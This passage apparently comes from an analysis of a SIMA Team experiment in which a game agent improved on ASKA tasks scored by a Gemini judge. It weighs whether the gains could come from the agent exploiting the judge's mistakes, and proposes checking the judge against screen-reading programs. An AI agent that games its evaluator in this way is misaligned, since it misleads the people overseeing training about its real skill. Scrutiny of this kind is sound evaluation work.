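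On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, the original agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than experienced human players'.

Gemini gave all of these scores, including those for human players, so the results show that the agent got better at earning high scores from Gemini. This would also happen if the agent had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. The SIMA Team had adjusted the rubric so that its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. That agreement is useful evidence that higher scores tended to mean better play, but it doesn't show that 50 is the right threshold for success. The team collected the attempts for this check separately, so the check may not cover behavior the agent learned later. They report no error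 rate for the judge.

A separate test in a second experiment gives more convincing evidence that the agent improved. In that experiment, another Gemini model also invented the tasks, concentrating on skills where the agent scored low. People then gave the trained agent instructions for working through ASKA's technology tree, in which each new item depends on earlier ones. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. An agent must actually gather the materials for a shelter, not just appear to, before it can build one, so at least some of the improvement was real.

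This test doesn't show how many individual verdicts were right, and a false positive could do extra harm here. If Gemini wrongly approved the agent's attempts at crafting, the high score would lead the model that chose the tasks to give the agent less crafting practice. The SIMA Team's screen-reading programs could already check some ASKA tasks. Running them alongside Gemini during practice would have shown how often the two disagreed, and whether they disagreed more as the agent improved.
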